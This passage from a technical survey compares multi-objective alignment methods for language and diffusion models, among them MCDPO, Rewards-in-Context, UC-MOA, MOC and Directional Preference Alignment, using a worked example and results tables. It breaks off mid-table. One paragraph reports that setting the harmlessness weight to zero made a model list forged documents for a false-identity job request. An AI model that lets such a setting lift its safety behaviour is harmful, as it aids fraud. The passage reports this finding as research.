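Preference pairs can also train a model in the wrong direction on a single objective. When people prefer the less attractive of two images for other reasons, ordinary DPO trains the model to make less attractive images. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this in diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step from a random starting point.

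The method, MCDPO, gives the model a list with one entry per objective for each pair of training images. An entry is +1 if the first image beats the second on that objective, 0 if they tie and −1 if it loses. Training uses every pair twice, the second time with the images swapped and the signs of the entries flipped. For A and B in the running example, the list "win on helpfulness, lose on brevity" makes A the better reply, and the opposite list makes B better. To generate an image, the user normally requests a win on every objective.

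Jang and colleagues show that, with a flexible enough network, the model learns the reward Σ wᵢγᵢrᵢ plus a constant, where γᵢ is the request's entry for objective i, rᵢ is the score on that objective and wᵢ is a fixed weight. The request can only keep each weight, set it to zero or reverse its sign. Two objectives allow nine requests, and none makes B the single best reply. Asking for two wins leads to A or C, as ordinary weights do, and asking for two losses can lead to D. Users can choose which qualities matter but cannot specify a level, so this kind of conditioning still misses replies such as B that ordinary weights miss.

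MCDPO handles conflicting pairs well. The training data was a public collection of human choices between images, with added scores from four automatic judges, including one that rates attractiveness and CLIP, which rates how well an image matches the text. The experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, and counted how often its new images beat the original model's on six measures. On equal amounts of data, the average win rate was 81.1 per cent for MCDPO and 66.7 for DPO. When every training pair contained a conflict, MCDPO reached 77.0 per cent and DPO 59.0. The list "win on everything" never occurs in such data, so the model had generalised to a request it had not seen.

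Users can also choose which objectives to push after training:

| Request | Attractiveness win rate | Text match win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Win on everything | 91.8 | 57.6 |
| Win on attractiveness only | 95.8 | 49.3 |
| Win on text match only | 76.5 | 59.0 |
| Tie on attractiveness for the first 25 steps, then win | 90.6 | 59.6 |

The last request works because a diffusion model determines image content in the early steps and fine detail later. This timing gave a better compromise than either single-objective request, but the text match moved by only about ten points in all. Balanced training also depended on randomly replacing some entries with ties. Without this, attractiveness, which is easier to learn, reached 96.0 per cent and the text match fell to 49.2 per cent. The automatic judges also limit the method, because the model can learn only from the wins and losses they assign.

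### When asking for the maximum made no difference

In *Unified Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) report a negative result for a simpler kind of conditioning. They wrote each reply's reward into its prompt as a number with two decimal places and otherwise ran ordinary DPO on LLaMA-13B. The reward was 0.95 times a safety score plus 0.05 times a readability score. At test time they requested the maximum reward, 1.0.

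| Method | Unsafe results (%) | Readability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.2 | 0.29 |
| DPO with the reward in the prompt | 51.5 | 0.28 |
| Unified Preference Optimization, built on DPO | 27.0 | 0.43 |

The middle column gives the share of safety checks on which the model's reply was worse than the reply people had preferred in the dataset. It covers the tenth of the test prompts most likely to provoke unsafe replies. Requesting the maximum changed neither measure by more than the margin of error.

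Badrinath and colleagues suggest two reasons. Fewer than 5 per cent of the training replies were unsafe, so the training data had few examples of such replies, which the number was meant to rule out. The reply people preferred was also often worse on these objectives. It was less safe than the rejected reply in 22 per cent of pairs and less readable in 54 per cent. In those pairs DPO lowers the probability of the safer or more readable reply, even though that reply's prompt carries the higher reward.

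The choice of reward probably made things worse. A completely safe reply scores 0.95 if it is hard to read and 1.00 if it is very easy to read, so readability can change the number in the prompt by only 0.05.

Their own method drops the target and adds a second loss that does not use pairs. This loss raises the probability of high-reward replies more strongly, whether or not people preferred them. Designers set weights on safety and readability before training, so a user cannot request a level afterwards.

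Badrinath and colleagues count CPO among the methods limited by training on pairs, but they did not test it. In CPO the request determines which reply is better, whereas their experiment kept people's original choice regardless of the number in the prompt. A closer parallel to their experiment is the model that Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on scores and then trained with ordinary DPO, which also responded little to the requested level.

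## Rewards-in-Context: turning weights into target rewards

SteerLM and Controllable Preference Optimization leave the user to choose the levels, and a user can easily choose levels that no reply meets. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) also trained a language model to read target scores in its prompt. But users of their method, RiC, supply weights, which a formula turns into target scores.

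### Two stages of training

Yang and colleagues start with a dataset of questions and replies, and score every reply with a separate reward model for each quality. They rescale each reward to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then write the scores into the prompt to one decimal place, each after a marker that identifies the reward. As in SteerLM, the language model learns to produce each reply, good or bad, from the question and the scores.

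Few replies in such a dataset score highly on several rewards at once. A second stage therefore produces more of them:

1. The program picks 20,000 training questions at random and gives each a target near the front, with the maximum for every reward except one and a random value for that one.
2. The model writes a reply to each question, and the reward models score it.
3. The program discards every reply that fails to exceed a threshold on any reward. The threshold for a reward is the level that 70 per cent of replies do not exceed.
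4. The model trains on the remaining replies, labelled with the scores they earned, and on half as many replies from the original data that passed the same filter.

A reply survives step 3 if it beats the threshold on at least one reward. Suppose the replies in the running example, A (10,0), B (4,4), C (0,10) and D (2,2), are equally common. The threshold on each objective is then 4, because three of the four replies score 4 or less. A and C pass. B scores exactly 4 on both objectives, so the filter removes it along with D, although B is Pareto-optimal and D is not. The model was trained on B in the first stage and may still produce it, but the second stage reinforces only the extremes. Yang and colleagues tested the parts separately and found that most of the improvement came from the new replies, while the filter added only a little. A designer who wants balanced replies could therefore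 leave out the filter and lose little of the improvement.

### How RiC differs from SteerLM

Yang and colleagues name three differences between Rewards-in-Context and SteerLM. First, SteerLM does not consider trade-offs between attributes or try to reach the Pareto front. This criticism is fair, since SteerLM's designers mostly tested one default target.

SteerLM also has only a few whole-number levels per attribute, which might stop a model from generalising to scores higher than those in its data. RiC's scores run from about −4 to 4 in steps of 0.1, or about 80 levels. The RiC paper doesn't test whether the finer scale helps, and SteerLM is not among its baselines.

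The third difference is in the second stage of training, where SteerLM requests combinations of scores that occur in its data, while RiC requests combinations near the front, whether or not any reply has achieved them. RiC's requests are more ambitious but more often impossible. The relabelling in step 4 makes impossible requests harmless during training.

### From weights to a target

After training, Rewards-in-Context converts the user's weights into target scores for the prompt. Let wᵢ be the weight on reward i, and let zᵢ be its target level, on a scale from 0 (the lowest reward) to 1 (the highest). Yang and colleagues choose the achievable combination of levels that maximises the weighted sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂.

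Nobody knows which combinations are achievable, so they assume a shape. For two rewards, it is the region where

z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ ≤ 1, with p greater than 1.

For p = 2 this is a quarter of a disc. For any p above 1 the region is convex, so its edge has no dents. Raising zᵢ slightly adds wᵢ to the weighted sum per unit and uses up pzᵢᵖ⁻¹ of the limit. At the best point, the ratio of gain to use must be equal for all rewards, since otherwise lowering one level and raising another would increase the sum. This makes zᵢ proportional to wᵢ^(1/(p−1)), and the limit of 1 fixes the scale. For p = 2 the result is

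zᵢ = wᵢ / √(w₁² + w₂²).

With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the square root of the sum of squared weights is 0.76, and dividing each weight by it gives levels of 0.92 and 0.39. If rewards run from 0 to 10, the target rewards are (9.2, 3.9).

As p grows, the region approaches a full square, in which every reward can reach its maximum at once. The user's weights then have no effect, because the best point is always the top corner. Yang and colleagues fix this by shrinking the square on the side of the less important reward. With N rewards, any reward whose weight is at least 1/N gets its maximum, and any other gets a level of N × wᵢ. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) now give (10, 6). The main experiments used this practical rule. The table compares it with the quadratic rule (p = 2) and with a linear rule that sets each level equal to its weight.

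| Weights | Linear rule | Quadratic rule | Practical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| (0.7, 0.3) | (7, 3) | (9.2, 3.9) | (10, 6) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (5, 5) | (7.1, 7.1) | (10, 10) |
| (0.3, 0.7) | (3, 7) | (3.9, 9.2) | (6, 10) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0, 10) |

For any weights, the linear and quadratic targets have the same proportions, but the quadratic target is further out.

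The derivation also assumes that the model's outputs reach the requested reward levels, at least up to a linear rescaling. Neither assumption holds in the running example. No single reply comes near (7.1, 7.1), and even a mixture of A and C averages only (5, 5).

Still, turning weights into a target could in principle lead to B. An achievement function that compared the four replies with the practical rule's targets would rank B first for every helpfulness weight between about 0.3 and 0.7, but RiC has no such function. No training example carries the label (10,10), so requesting it has the same problem as requesting (8,8) in SteerLM.

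The target rewards are also extreme in practice. To keep a few outliers from setting the range, the program takes the ends of the scale from 50,000 random draws from a standard normal distribution, which gives roughly −4 and 4. If the rewards followed that distribution, about one reply in 30,000 would reach 4 on a single reward, but equal weights set the target at 4 for every reward.

### What a user of weights cannot ask for

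The trained model accepts any list of scores, but the weights can produce only one curve of targets. With two rewards, the practical rule's targets all lie on the top and right edges of the square. A user who sets weights therefore cannot ask for (4,4), or for medium levels of both verbosity and another attribute. An operator could skip the formula and write scores directly into the prompt, which would make RiC much like SteerLM.

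With three or more rewards, the practical rule also gives some different preferences the same target. For example, weights of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) both become (10, 10, 3).

In RiC, a weight of zero requests the lowest level of a reward, whereas in a weighted sum it means that the reward is ignored. A user who puts no weight on harmlessness is therefore asking for a harmful reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to get a job at a bank under a false identity. With no weight on harmlessness, the model listed the forged documents to obtain. With equal weights, it gave ordinary advice on applying for jobs, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it replied that it didn't understand the question. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit the scores in the prompt, and they recommend additional filters.

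### Tests on Llama 2

The main experiments fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 2 7B on two tasks. In the assistant task, three public reward models scored replies for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. In the Reddit summarisation task, two reward models predicted which summaries people prefer, and a third checked whether a summary was faithful to the post.

The two main baselines were multi-objective reinforcement learning and Rewarded Soups. Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains a separate model for each weighting to maximise the weighted sum of rewards. Rewarded Soups trains one model per reward, then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. Each method answered 2,000 test prompts per weighting, and its average rewards gave one point on the plot.

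RiC's points formed the outermost curve on all four pairs of rewards. With equal weights on three rewards, it gave the most balanced results. It worked with models of one, three and seven billion parameters, and larger models generally did better.

RiC's lead over the baselines was largest on summarisation. The original Llama 2 writes faithful summaries that people do not much like. Both baselines start from a version fine-tuned on preferred summaries. That version had lost some faithfulness, and reinforcement learning did little to restore it. RiC trains the original model, so part of its advantage may come from its starting model rather than from using targets.

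The other advantage is cost. The table gives the computing time for the assistant task with two rewards.

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective reinforcement learning, five weightings | 5 | 1,477 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | 623 |
| RiC, first stage only | 1 | 54 |
| RiC, one round of the second stage | 1 | 104 |
| RiC, two rounds of the second stage | 1 | 153 |

Each reinforcement learning run took about 300 hours, and RiC took roughly half that. It would save time even for an operator who needed only one weighting.

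The quadratic and practical rules gave better fronts than the linear rule on both tasks, and their fronts were almost indistinguishable. On RiC's standardised scale, the linear rule turns equal weights into target scores of 0, the average. A model trained to match scores then aims for an average reply, just as it returns D when asked for (2,2). For the same weights, the quadratic rule sets targets about 1.7 standard deviations above average, and the practical rule sets them 4 above. Since the higher targets brought no clear gain, the model was probably already close to its best with the quadratic rule.

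RiC worked poorly when two rewards tended to rise together. Yang and colleagues tested two reward models trained on similar data (correlation 0.60) and the length and reading level of summaries (correlation 0.35), and found no clear front in either case. They suspect that the model learned the correlation, followed one score and ignored the other. This matters for attributes like those in HelpSteer, where helpfulness and correctness are very strongly correlated.

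They also applied the first stage to images, fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on about 120,000 pictures. The two rewards were predicted attractiveness and how small the file became after compression, which favours plain images. The team then generated 1,000 images from 1,000 captions. More weight on attractiveness gave more detailed pictures that compressed less well. RiC could beat the original model on both rewards, and the original model had no way to respond to the weights.

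### What an average over prompts hides

Each point in the language experiments averages the rewards of 2,000 replies, so it doesn't show what kind of reply any one reader received. Averaging over prompts has the same effect as averaging over random choices. If all 2,000 prompts had the same four possible replies, a model that answered half of them with A and half with C would score (5,5) and appear better than one that always answered with B.

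A method that reliably found non-supported replies could therefore look worse on this test than one that never did. Checking whether a method finds them would require scores for individual prompts. A researcher could sample many replies to one prompt, identify the non-supported ones, and test whether the model returns one of them when given that reply's scores as the target.

The same reasoning applies to RiC's lead over multi-objective reinforcement learning. Without the penalty for moving away from the reference model, perfectly trained weight-based models could reach every corner of the front of averages. The gap between the two curves therefore comes from differences in training and starting point, not from outcomes that weights cannot reach.

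### Can a language model read the scores?

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *UC-MOA* that language models handle numbers unreliably, citing the finding that models often fail to tell whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. RiC writes every score to one decimal place, so this particular confusion can't arise, and fine-tuning gives the model many examples of what each score means.

A more general difficulty is that a language model processes text in pieces called tokens and may split a number such as 3.8 into three of them. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) discusses this for models that write scores. Using one token per level avoids the split but forces rounding, so 3.6 and 4.4 both become 4.

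Cheng and colleagues replace the scores in the prompt with a single symbol that stands for a kind of trade-off:

1. They train ten small neural networks, called utility functions, which each turn a list of rewards into one number. Raising any reward always raises that number. Training also pushes the ten functions apart, so that they represent different tastes.
2. For each training reply, the program calculates its percentile among all replies under each function. It writes the index of the function with the highest percentile into the prompt.
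3. The language model learns to produce the reply from the question and the index. It then writes new replies, and the program filters and relabels them for further training, much as in RiC.
4. When someone uses the model, the linear rule turns their weights into target rewards. The program chooses the function that gives this target the highest value and writes its index into the prompt.

The user still supplies weights, and the program still calculates a target, but the language model receives symbols instead of numbers. This represents preferences less precisely, because ten symbols have to cover all of them.

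Non-linear functions can favour B. Suppose one function is based on helpfulness, a second on brevity and a third on the smaller of the two scores. The third ranks B first. But the index in step 2 shows only which function suits a reply best, not whether the reply is good. If the four replies are equally common, D comes second under the third function and third under the other two. B and D therefore carry the third function's index, and a model trained on these labels would return each of them half the time when given that index. The later filtering has to remove replies like D.

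This also limits a theorem in the paper, which states that the replies for each index have a Pareto-optimal distribution of rewards. The proof assumes that the model maximises the average value of the corresponding function. The result then follows almost immediately, because a dominated distribution cannot maximise a function that rises with every reward. But learning from labelled replies does not guarantee that the model maximises this average.

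In experiments, again on Llama 2 7B, UC-MOA's front lay outside RiC's in most places. UC-MOA took 11.3 GPU hours to train on the assistant task and 2.8 on summarisation, compared with 20.3 and 5.7 for RiC. The symbols are probably not the only reason for the shorter training times, because UC-MOA's listed settings generate 1,000 samples in the second stage, whereas RiC's original version generated 20,000 per round.

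Twelve volunteers also compared the two models' replies to five prompts that asked for something both funny and useful, and they preferred UC-MOA's in 46 of 60 votes. Because the votes cover only five pairs of replies, they are weaker evidence than 60 independent comparisons would be. Each prompt also described the desired balance in words, so the study didn't test whether the symbol controlled the reply.

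In one test of control, Cheng and colleagues requested the ninth function and scored the replies under all ten. The replies averaged 0.68 under the ninth and between 0.49 and 0.58 under the others. They report this test only for the ninth function, so it is unclear whether the ninth would have scored highest whichever function they requested.

Five functions gave a slightly narrower front than ten, and fifteen brought no real improvement. With linear functions instead of non-linear ones, the method still worked well, but not as well as the full version. None of these tests compares symbols with numbers while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show that reading numbers was RiC's weakness.

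More recently, *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) showed that numeric instructions such as "formality: 2/7" control a model poorly when it has had no special training with them. On 29 of 35 dimensions, the style responded less to these numbers than to steering the model during generation. The comparison depends partly on the range of steering strengths the researchers chose.

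In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), the target was one of five levels of text difficulty. With a single prompt, 68 to 79 per cent of samples missed the requested level. The texts were too easy at the two lowest levels and too hard at the other three. The researchers then added a program that measured each text and had the model edit it until it fit. Three models, including gpt-5-mini, hit the level in 92.5 to 98.8 per cent of cases, after fewer than two rounds of editing on average. Checking the output helps regardless of why the model missed the target, so it could also be added to RiC.

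*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts RiC, which puts the numbers in the prompt, with methods such as CLP, which feeds the weights directly into the model's attention layers. These layers determine how tokens influence one another.

### A rival that builds the target into training

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, criticise RiC because it imitates replies and never directly pushes the model towards higher rewards. Their method, MOC, writes the user's weights into the prompt and trains one model by reinforcement learning. Training raises the weighted sum of rewards but adds a penalty when the average rewards are too far from the weights. After rescaling, weights of (0.7, 0.3) therefore also serve as target levels of 0.7 and 0.3. This resembles RiC's linear rule, except that MOC applies it during training.

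A small simulation shows the penalty's effect. A fisherman divides 200 steps between catching fish and gathering wood, and each attempt succeeds half the time, so the front is a straight line on which the two totals add up to 100. Training on the weighted sum alone led to results dominated by one of the two goods, as expected on a straight front, where no compromise has a higher weighted sum than the better of the two extremes. With the penalty, MOC's single policy came close to the requested proportions.

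The language experiments repeated RiC's assistant task on Llama 2 7B. Kendall's tau measures whether the balance between two rewards shifts in the same order as the weights, and a value of 1 means the orders always match.

| Measure | Rewards | RiC | MOC | Multi-objective RL | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | Humour, helpfulness | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
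| Hypervolume | Humour, helpfulness | 6.69 | 14.18 | 6.77 | 6.10 |
| Hypervolume | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 9.26 | 10.22 | 9.05 | 8.91 |

RiC followed the order of the weights least well. Its 11 weightings form 55 pairs, and its tau of 0.78 means about six of them were in the wrong order. A user who moved the weight slightly towards humour could get a less humorous model. Multi-objective reinforcement learning had an easier test, with only five widely spaced weightings.

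The hypervolumes also weaken the original claim that RiC beats multi-objective reinforcement learning, because RiC was slightly ahead on one pair of rewards and slightly behind on the other. RiC still took far less compute to train, and its outcomes were more spread out than those of either older method.

On four random sets of weights not used to train MOC, MOC had a higher hypervolume than RiC for both pairs of rewards. MOC's designers ran all these comparisons. MOC's penalty also applies to average rewards, so a model could satisfy it for equal weights by answering half the prompts with A and half with C.

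## Directional Preference Alignment: a direction that acts as a weight vector

Wang and colleagues objected that SteerLM accepts target scores that no reply can achieve. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), avoids this problem by asking users for a direction instead of levels, because every direction has a best reply.

### Keeping one reply in sixteen

The direction is a unit vector, a list of numbers whose squares add up to 1. For helpfulness and verbosity it might be (0.8, −0.6), and the program writes it into the prompt. Verbosity scores rise with length, so the minus sign asks for a shorter reply. For a direction (v₁, v₂), a reply with helpfulness r₁ and verbosity r₂ earns

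R = v₁r₁ + v₂r₂.

R is the inner product of the direction and the scores, so it is a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that can be negative.

The scores, from 0 to 100, come from a reward model. Wang and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer, for its verbosity ratings, and on UltraFeedback, a public collection of 64,000 prompts whose replies GPT-4 has rated. They then trained the language model in four rounds. In each round:

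1. The program draws five random directions for each prompt, and the current model writes 16 replies for each direction.
2. The reward model scores the replies. For each direction, the program keeps the reply with the highest R and discards the other 15.
3. A fresh copy of the starting model learns to produce the kept replies from the prompt and the direction.

The rounds alternate between two halves of the prompts so the model never writes replies to prompts it has just trained on. Each round takes about 60 GPU hours.

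The first round needs a model that can already vary its replies on request, so Wang and colleagues had a SteerLM model write 80 replies to each prompt, using many different target scores.

### Which replies a direction can select

The running example uses brevity scores, so verbosity is 10 minus brevity. The (helpfulness, verbosity) scores are (10,10) for A, (4,6) for B, (0,0) for C and (2,8) for D. The table gives R for four directions.

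| Direction | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 2 | −0.4 | 0 | −3.2 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0 | −1.4 | 0 | −4.2 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 4.2 |

The direction (0.8, −0.6) ranks the replies exactly as weights of 57 per cent on helpfulness and 43 per cent on brevity would, and it selects A, the full tutorial. No direction selects B, because B lies inside the triangle formed by A, C and D. The last row shows a further risk of negative weights. Someone who values helpfulness but enters a negative number for it can get D, which B dominates.

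Wang and colleagues trained only on directions between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71), an eighth of the circle. They reasoned that there was no need to encourage length because longer replies already tend to score higher on helpfulness. In the example, A has the highest R for all these directions, tying with C at (0.71, −0.71).

The program keeps the best of 16 sampled replies, which may not include the best possible reply, so it could occasionally keep B. If all four replies are equally likely and the direction is (0.8, −0.6), it can keep B only when the sample contains neither A nor C, which happens about once in 65,000 runs.

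### Feasible by construction

In a table comparing alignment methods, Wang and colleagues credit DPA with a "feasibility guarantee" that SteerLM lacks. They are right, because DPA users cannot make an impossible request. But the guarantee does not ensure that the reply resembles what the user had in mind, and no DPA request leads to B.

To justify this choice, Wang and colleagues write that linear combinations can "sufficiently cover a significant area of the Pareto front". They neither prove this nor measure the area. The claim is reasonable for averages over many prompts, as it is for other weight-based methods. But DPA selects its replies one prompt at a time, and in the running example it selects only A under its training directions.

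Coverage can be poor even on a front with no dents. On the smooth front from the first section, brevity is 10 − h²/10 when helpfulness is h. For a direction θ degrees below (1, 0), the best reply has a helpfulness of 5/tan θ, capped at 10. Every angle from 0 to about 27 degrees leads to the same reply, with a helpfulness of 10 and no brevity. Since DPA draws its angles evenly between 0 and 45 degrees, about 59 per cent of its training directions would lead to that reply. The rest cover helpfulness from 5 to 10, and none leads to a reply briefer than the one at helpfulness 5.

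### Results on Mistral-7B

Wang and colleagues compared DPA with Zephyr-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model and used UltraFeedback. On 2,000 validation prompts, DPA's average rewards dominated those of DPO, SteerLM and the starting model from the first round onwards, and they improved with each round.

The reward model that produced these averages also picked DPA's training replies, which favours DPA. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a more independent test, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with reference answers. On this test, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and their reward model have different preferences. The evidence supports the claim that DPA can control length without an obvious loss of quality, but not that it produces a better model than DPO.

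The experiments also do not test the objection to SteerLM. Wang and colleagues paired each of five verbosity levels with the highest helpfulness found at that level in UltraFeedback. Some of these targets may have been impossible for particular prompts, but the results do not separate those prompts from the others.

### Following a ray to the front

Mahapatra and Rajan use the user's numbers as a ray. Their Exact Pareto Optimal search trains a network on several losses, l₁, l₂ and so on, with a preference rᵢ for each. It looks for a Pareto-optimal network at which

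r₁l₁ = r₂l₂ = … = rₘlₘ.

Ordinary multi-objective gradient descent takes only steps that raise none of the losses, so it stops at the first Pareto-optimal point it reaches. Exact Pareto Optimal search can continue from there because it also allows controlled ascent, in which some losses rise while others fall. Suppose the preference is (3,1), the front is the line l₁ + l₂ = 0.8 and training reaches (0.4, 0.4). Multiplying each loss by its preference weight gives 1.2 and 0.4, so the first loss is too high for the preference. The search then moves along the front, lowering l₁ and raising l₂, until it reaches (0.2, 0.6), where both products are 0.6.

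The target condition compares proportions, not a weighted total, so a non-convex Pareto front does not push the search towards its ends. Mahapatra and Rajan prove that, under mild assumptions, the search reaches an exact solution from any random starting point. However, their local definition of Pareto optimality requires only that no similar network dominates the solution, so a very different one still could.

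An exact solution exists only if the ray meets the front, and the ray (3,1) in the running example doesn't. The proof then guarantees nothing, as with an empty cone in a goal-conditioned GFlowNet. Mahapatra and Rajan also define a looser condition, which requires only that a higher-priority task have a loss no higher than that of a lower-priority task. In terms of scores, A and B both satisfy this condition for (3,1), so it doesn't decide between them. Another fallback is to maximise the smaller of helpfulness/3 and brevity. B then scores 1.33, D 0.67, and A and C 0, so the user gets B.

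The search cannot directly replace DPA's selection step because it needs gradients and produces one network per preference, whereas DPA trains one model for all its directions. The computation per step grows only linearly with the number of parameters, but He and colleagues think methods of this kind require too much computation for fine-tuning models with billions of parameters.

### Adding up parameter updates

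Erdogan (2026), in *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, applies the direction to the model's parameters instead of putting it in the prompt. The method, TS-DPO, uses DPO to train one parameter update for helpfulness and another for verbosity. The user then chooses a coefficient for each update, and the method adds the scaled updates to the base model.

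In an ordinary network, the combined effect of two updates may not equal the sum of their separate effects. TS-DPO therefore trains a linear approximation of the network around its starting parameters, where the effects do add. The coefficients on the two updates are not target levels, and they are not a pure direction either, because doubling both changes the result.

Erdogan tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and scored its replies to 100 prompts with DPA's reward model. In the table, the helpfulness coefficient stays at 1 while the verbosity coefficient increases. "Plain" means adding ordinary DPO updates, and lower verbosity is better.

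| Verbosity coefficient | TS-DPO: helpfulness | TS-DPO: verbosity | Plain: helpfulness | Plain: verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.8 | 55.1 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 56.6 | 59.7 | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| 2 | 55.8 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 24.4 |
| 3 | 51.7 | 37.1 | 33.3 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 44.7 | 20.6 | 33.1 | 10.0 |

TS-DPO's replies get shorter gradually and keep more of their helpfulness, although a coefficient of 1 made them longer. Plain updates collapse between coefficients of 1 and 2. But some published figures conflict. For plain updates with coefficients (1, 0), average helpfulness is listed as 31.5, 50.5 and 51.3 in three sweeps. Erdogan always took the most probable next token, so the same settings should have given the same replies. This inconsistency is as large as the collapse, so the comparison is tentative. Erdogan also could not compare TS-DPO with DPA, whose full training code is not public.

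Adding updates probably does not help with non-supported replies. If each reply were a single output of the linearised network, and each update raised a reply's score in proportion to the reply's rating, the coefficients would work like weights with a penalty for leaving the base model. They would favour B only if the base model already did.

### Borrowing from neighbouring directions

DPA's feasibility guarantee applies to its objective, but a trained model can still handle some directions badly. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested DPA on directions it had never trained on, 10 to 45 degrees on the other side of (1, 0), which favour longer replies. DPA uses the input direction as weights, and the prompt tells the model to maximise the weighted rating.

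Their remedy needs no further training. The program picks five directions within 30 degrees of the user's, generates one reply for each, scores all five replies with the user's direction and returns the best. The baseline generates five replies from the user's direction and picks the best in the same way. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the new method won, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

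| Model | UltraFeedback, 10° | UltraFeedback, 45° | HelpSteer2, 10° | HelpSteer2, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 55.1 | 69.1 | 54.9 | 68.8 |
| Zephyr-β | 51.5 | 51.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 51.8 | 52.4 | 52.1 | 94.3 |

For DPA, the new method's advantage grows with distance from the training range. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a second judge, the advantage at 45 degrees was smaller, with win rates of 57.6 per cent on UltraFeedback and 60.9 per cent on HelpSteer2. Human raters preferred the new method's replies on HelpSteer2 in 72.1 per cent of cases at 45 degrees, but in only 50.6 per cent at 20 degrees.

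Mao and colleagues attribute the gain to the neighbours being closer to what the model trained on. They prove that the method beats the baseline if neighbouring directions produce higher-scoring replies and small changes in direction barely affect the scores. For a user direction of 45 degrees, though, the neighbours lie between 15 and 75 degrees, all outside DPA's training range. Some are closer to that range than the user's direction is, but part of the gain may come from the variety of the five prompts. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was not trained on directions, also has the largest win rate in the table.

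The final choice is still the highest weighted sum, so B loses whenever A is among the five replies.

### One vector as both weights and levels

MOC, He and colleagues' method, uses its input both as weights and as target levels. How demanding the levels are depends on the scale. MOC rescales each reward as

(reward − running mean) / (2 × running standard deviation) + 1.

A level of 1 is therefore the running average, and every lower level is below average. Weights of (0.7, 0.3) set the target rewards 0.6 and 1.4 standard deviations below it. These low targets are less likely than RiC's to be impossible, although an uneven pair could still be hard to meet when two rewards rise together.

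MOC penalises any deviation from these levels, even a reward that is too high, so the penalty alone would pull the model towards mediocre replies. At each training step, MOC adjusts the balance between the penalty and the weighted sum of rewards to try to improve both. The penalty switches off when the average rewards are within a set tolerance of the target.

In the language experiments, MOC's outcomes were also more spread out than those of the other methods. The average distance between the outcomes for different weights was 1.52, against 1.31 for RiC and 1.08 for multi-objective reinforcement learning.

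Using the vector for both purposes restricts what a user can request. Its numbers must add up to 1, so raising the level for one reward lowers the level for another. A user who cares equally about two qualities has to enter (0.5, 0.5), and the penalty pushes the output toward one standard deviation below average on both.

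## Measuring whether language models land where they are asked

Many of the experiments so far, such as SteerLM's verbosity test, checked only whether a score rises when the user asks for a higher one. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured how far the result is from the request. They tested general-purpose language models, which take requests in plain English and have no special training on attribute scores.

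### Putting texts and requests on one map

In the test, a model rewrites a text to change some of its attributes. Fixed formulas score each text because they always give the same text the same score, while a language model acting as judge may not.

| Attribute | Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | US school grade, from words per sentence and syllables per word | 2.8 | 12.9 |
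| Formality | Share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, compared with pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Diversity of vocabulary | Average number of words before too many of them are repeats | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

Each scale is set so that the range from 0 to 1 covers the middle 95 per cent of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, book extracts and television recaps. A text's four levels place it at one point in what Chang and colleagues call goal-space, and a request is another point in the same space.

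Tests based on real chat logs mostly contain common requests. Users often ask for text that is more formal and longer, but rarely for text that is more formal and shorter. A model could fail every rare request and still score well on average. Chang and colleagues therefore spread the requests evenly. For each text, a program picks three of the four attributes at random and moves each up or down by 0.1 to 0.7.

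Real texts cluster in some parts of the space, so the starting texts need balancing too. A classifier learns to distinguish the levels of real texts from random points. If it gives a text a probability P of being real, the text is sampled with weight (1 − P)/P. A typical text with P = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.25, and an unusual one with P = 0.2 gets 4. The results were similar without the weights.

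### Two ways to miss

Steering error is the straight-line distance between the requested point and the result, so it counts overshooting as a miss, as goal programming does. A user also needs to know what kind of miss it was, so Chang and colleagues split it into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the miss along the requested direction, divided by the distance the user asked for. It covers both too little change and too much.
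- Orthogonality, their measure of side effects, is the miss at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the distance the text actually moved.

Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3, about grade 5.8, and a formality of 0.4. The user asks for a difficulty of 0.7, about grade 9.9, and no change in formality. The target is (0.7, 0.4).

| Rewrite | Levels | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
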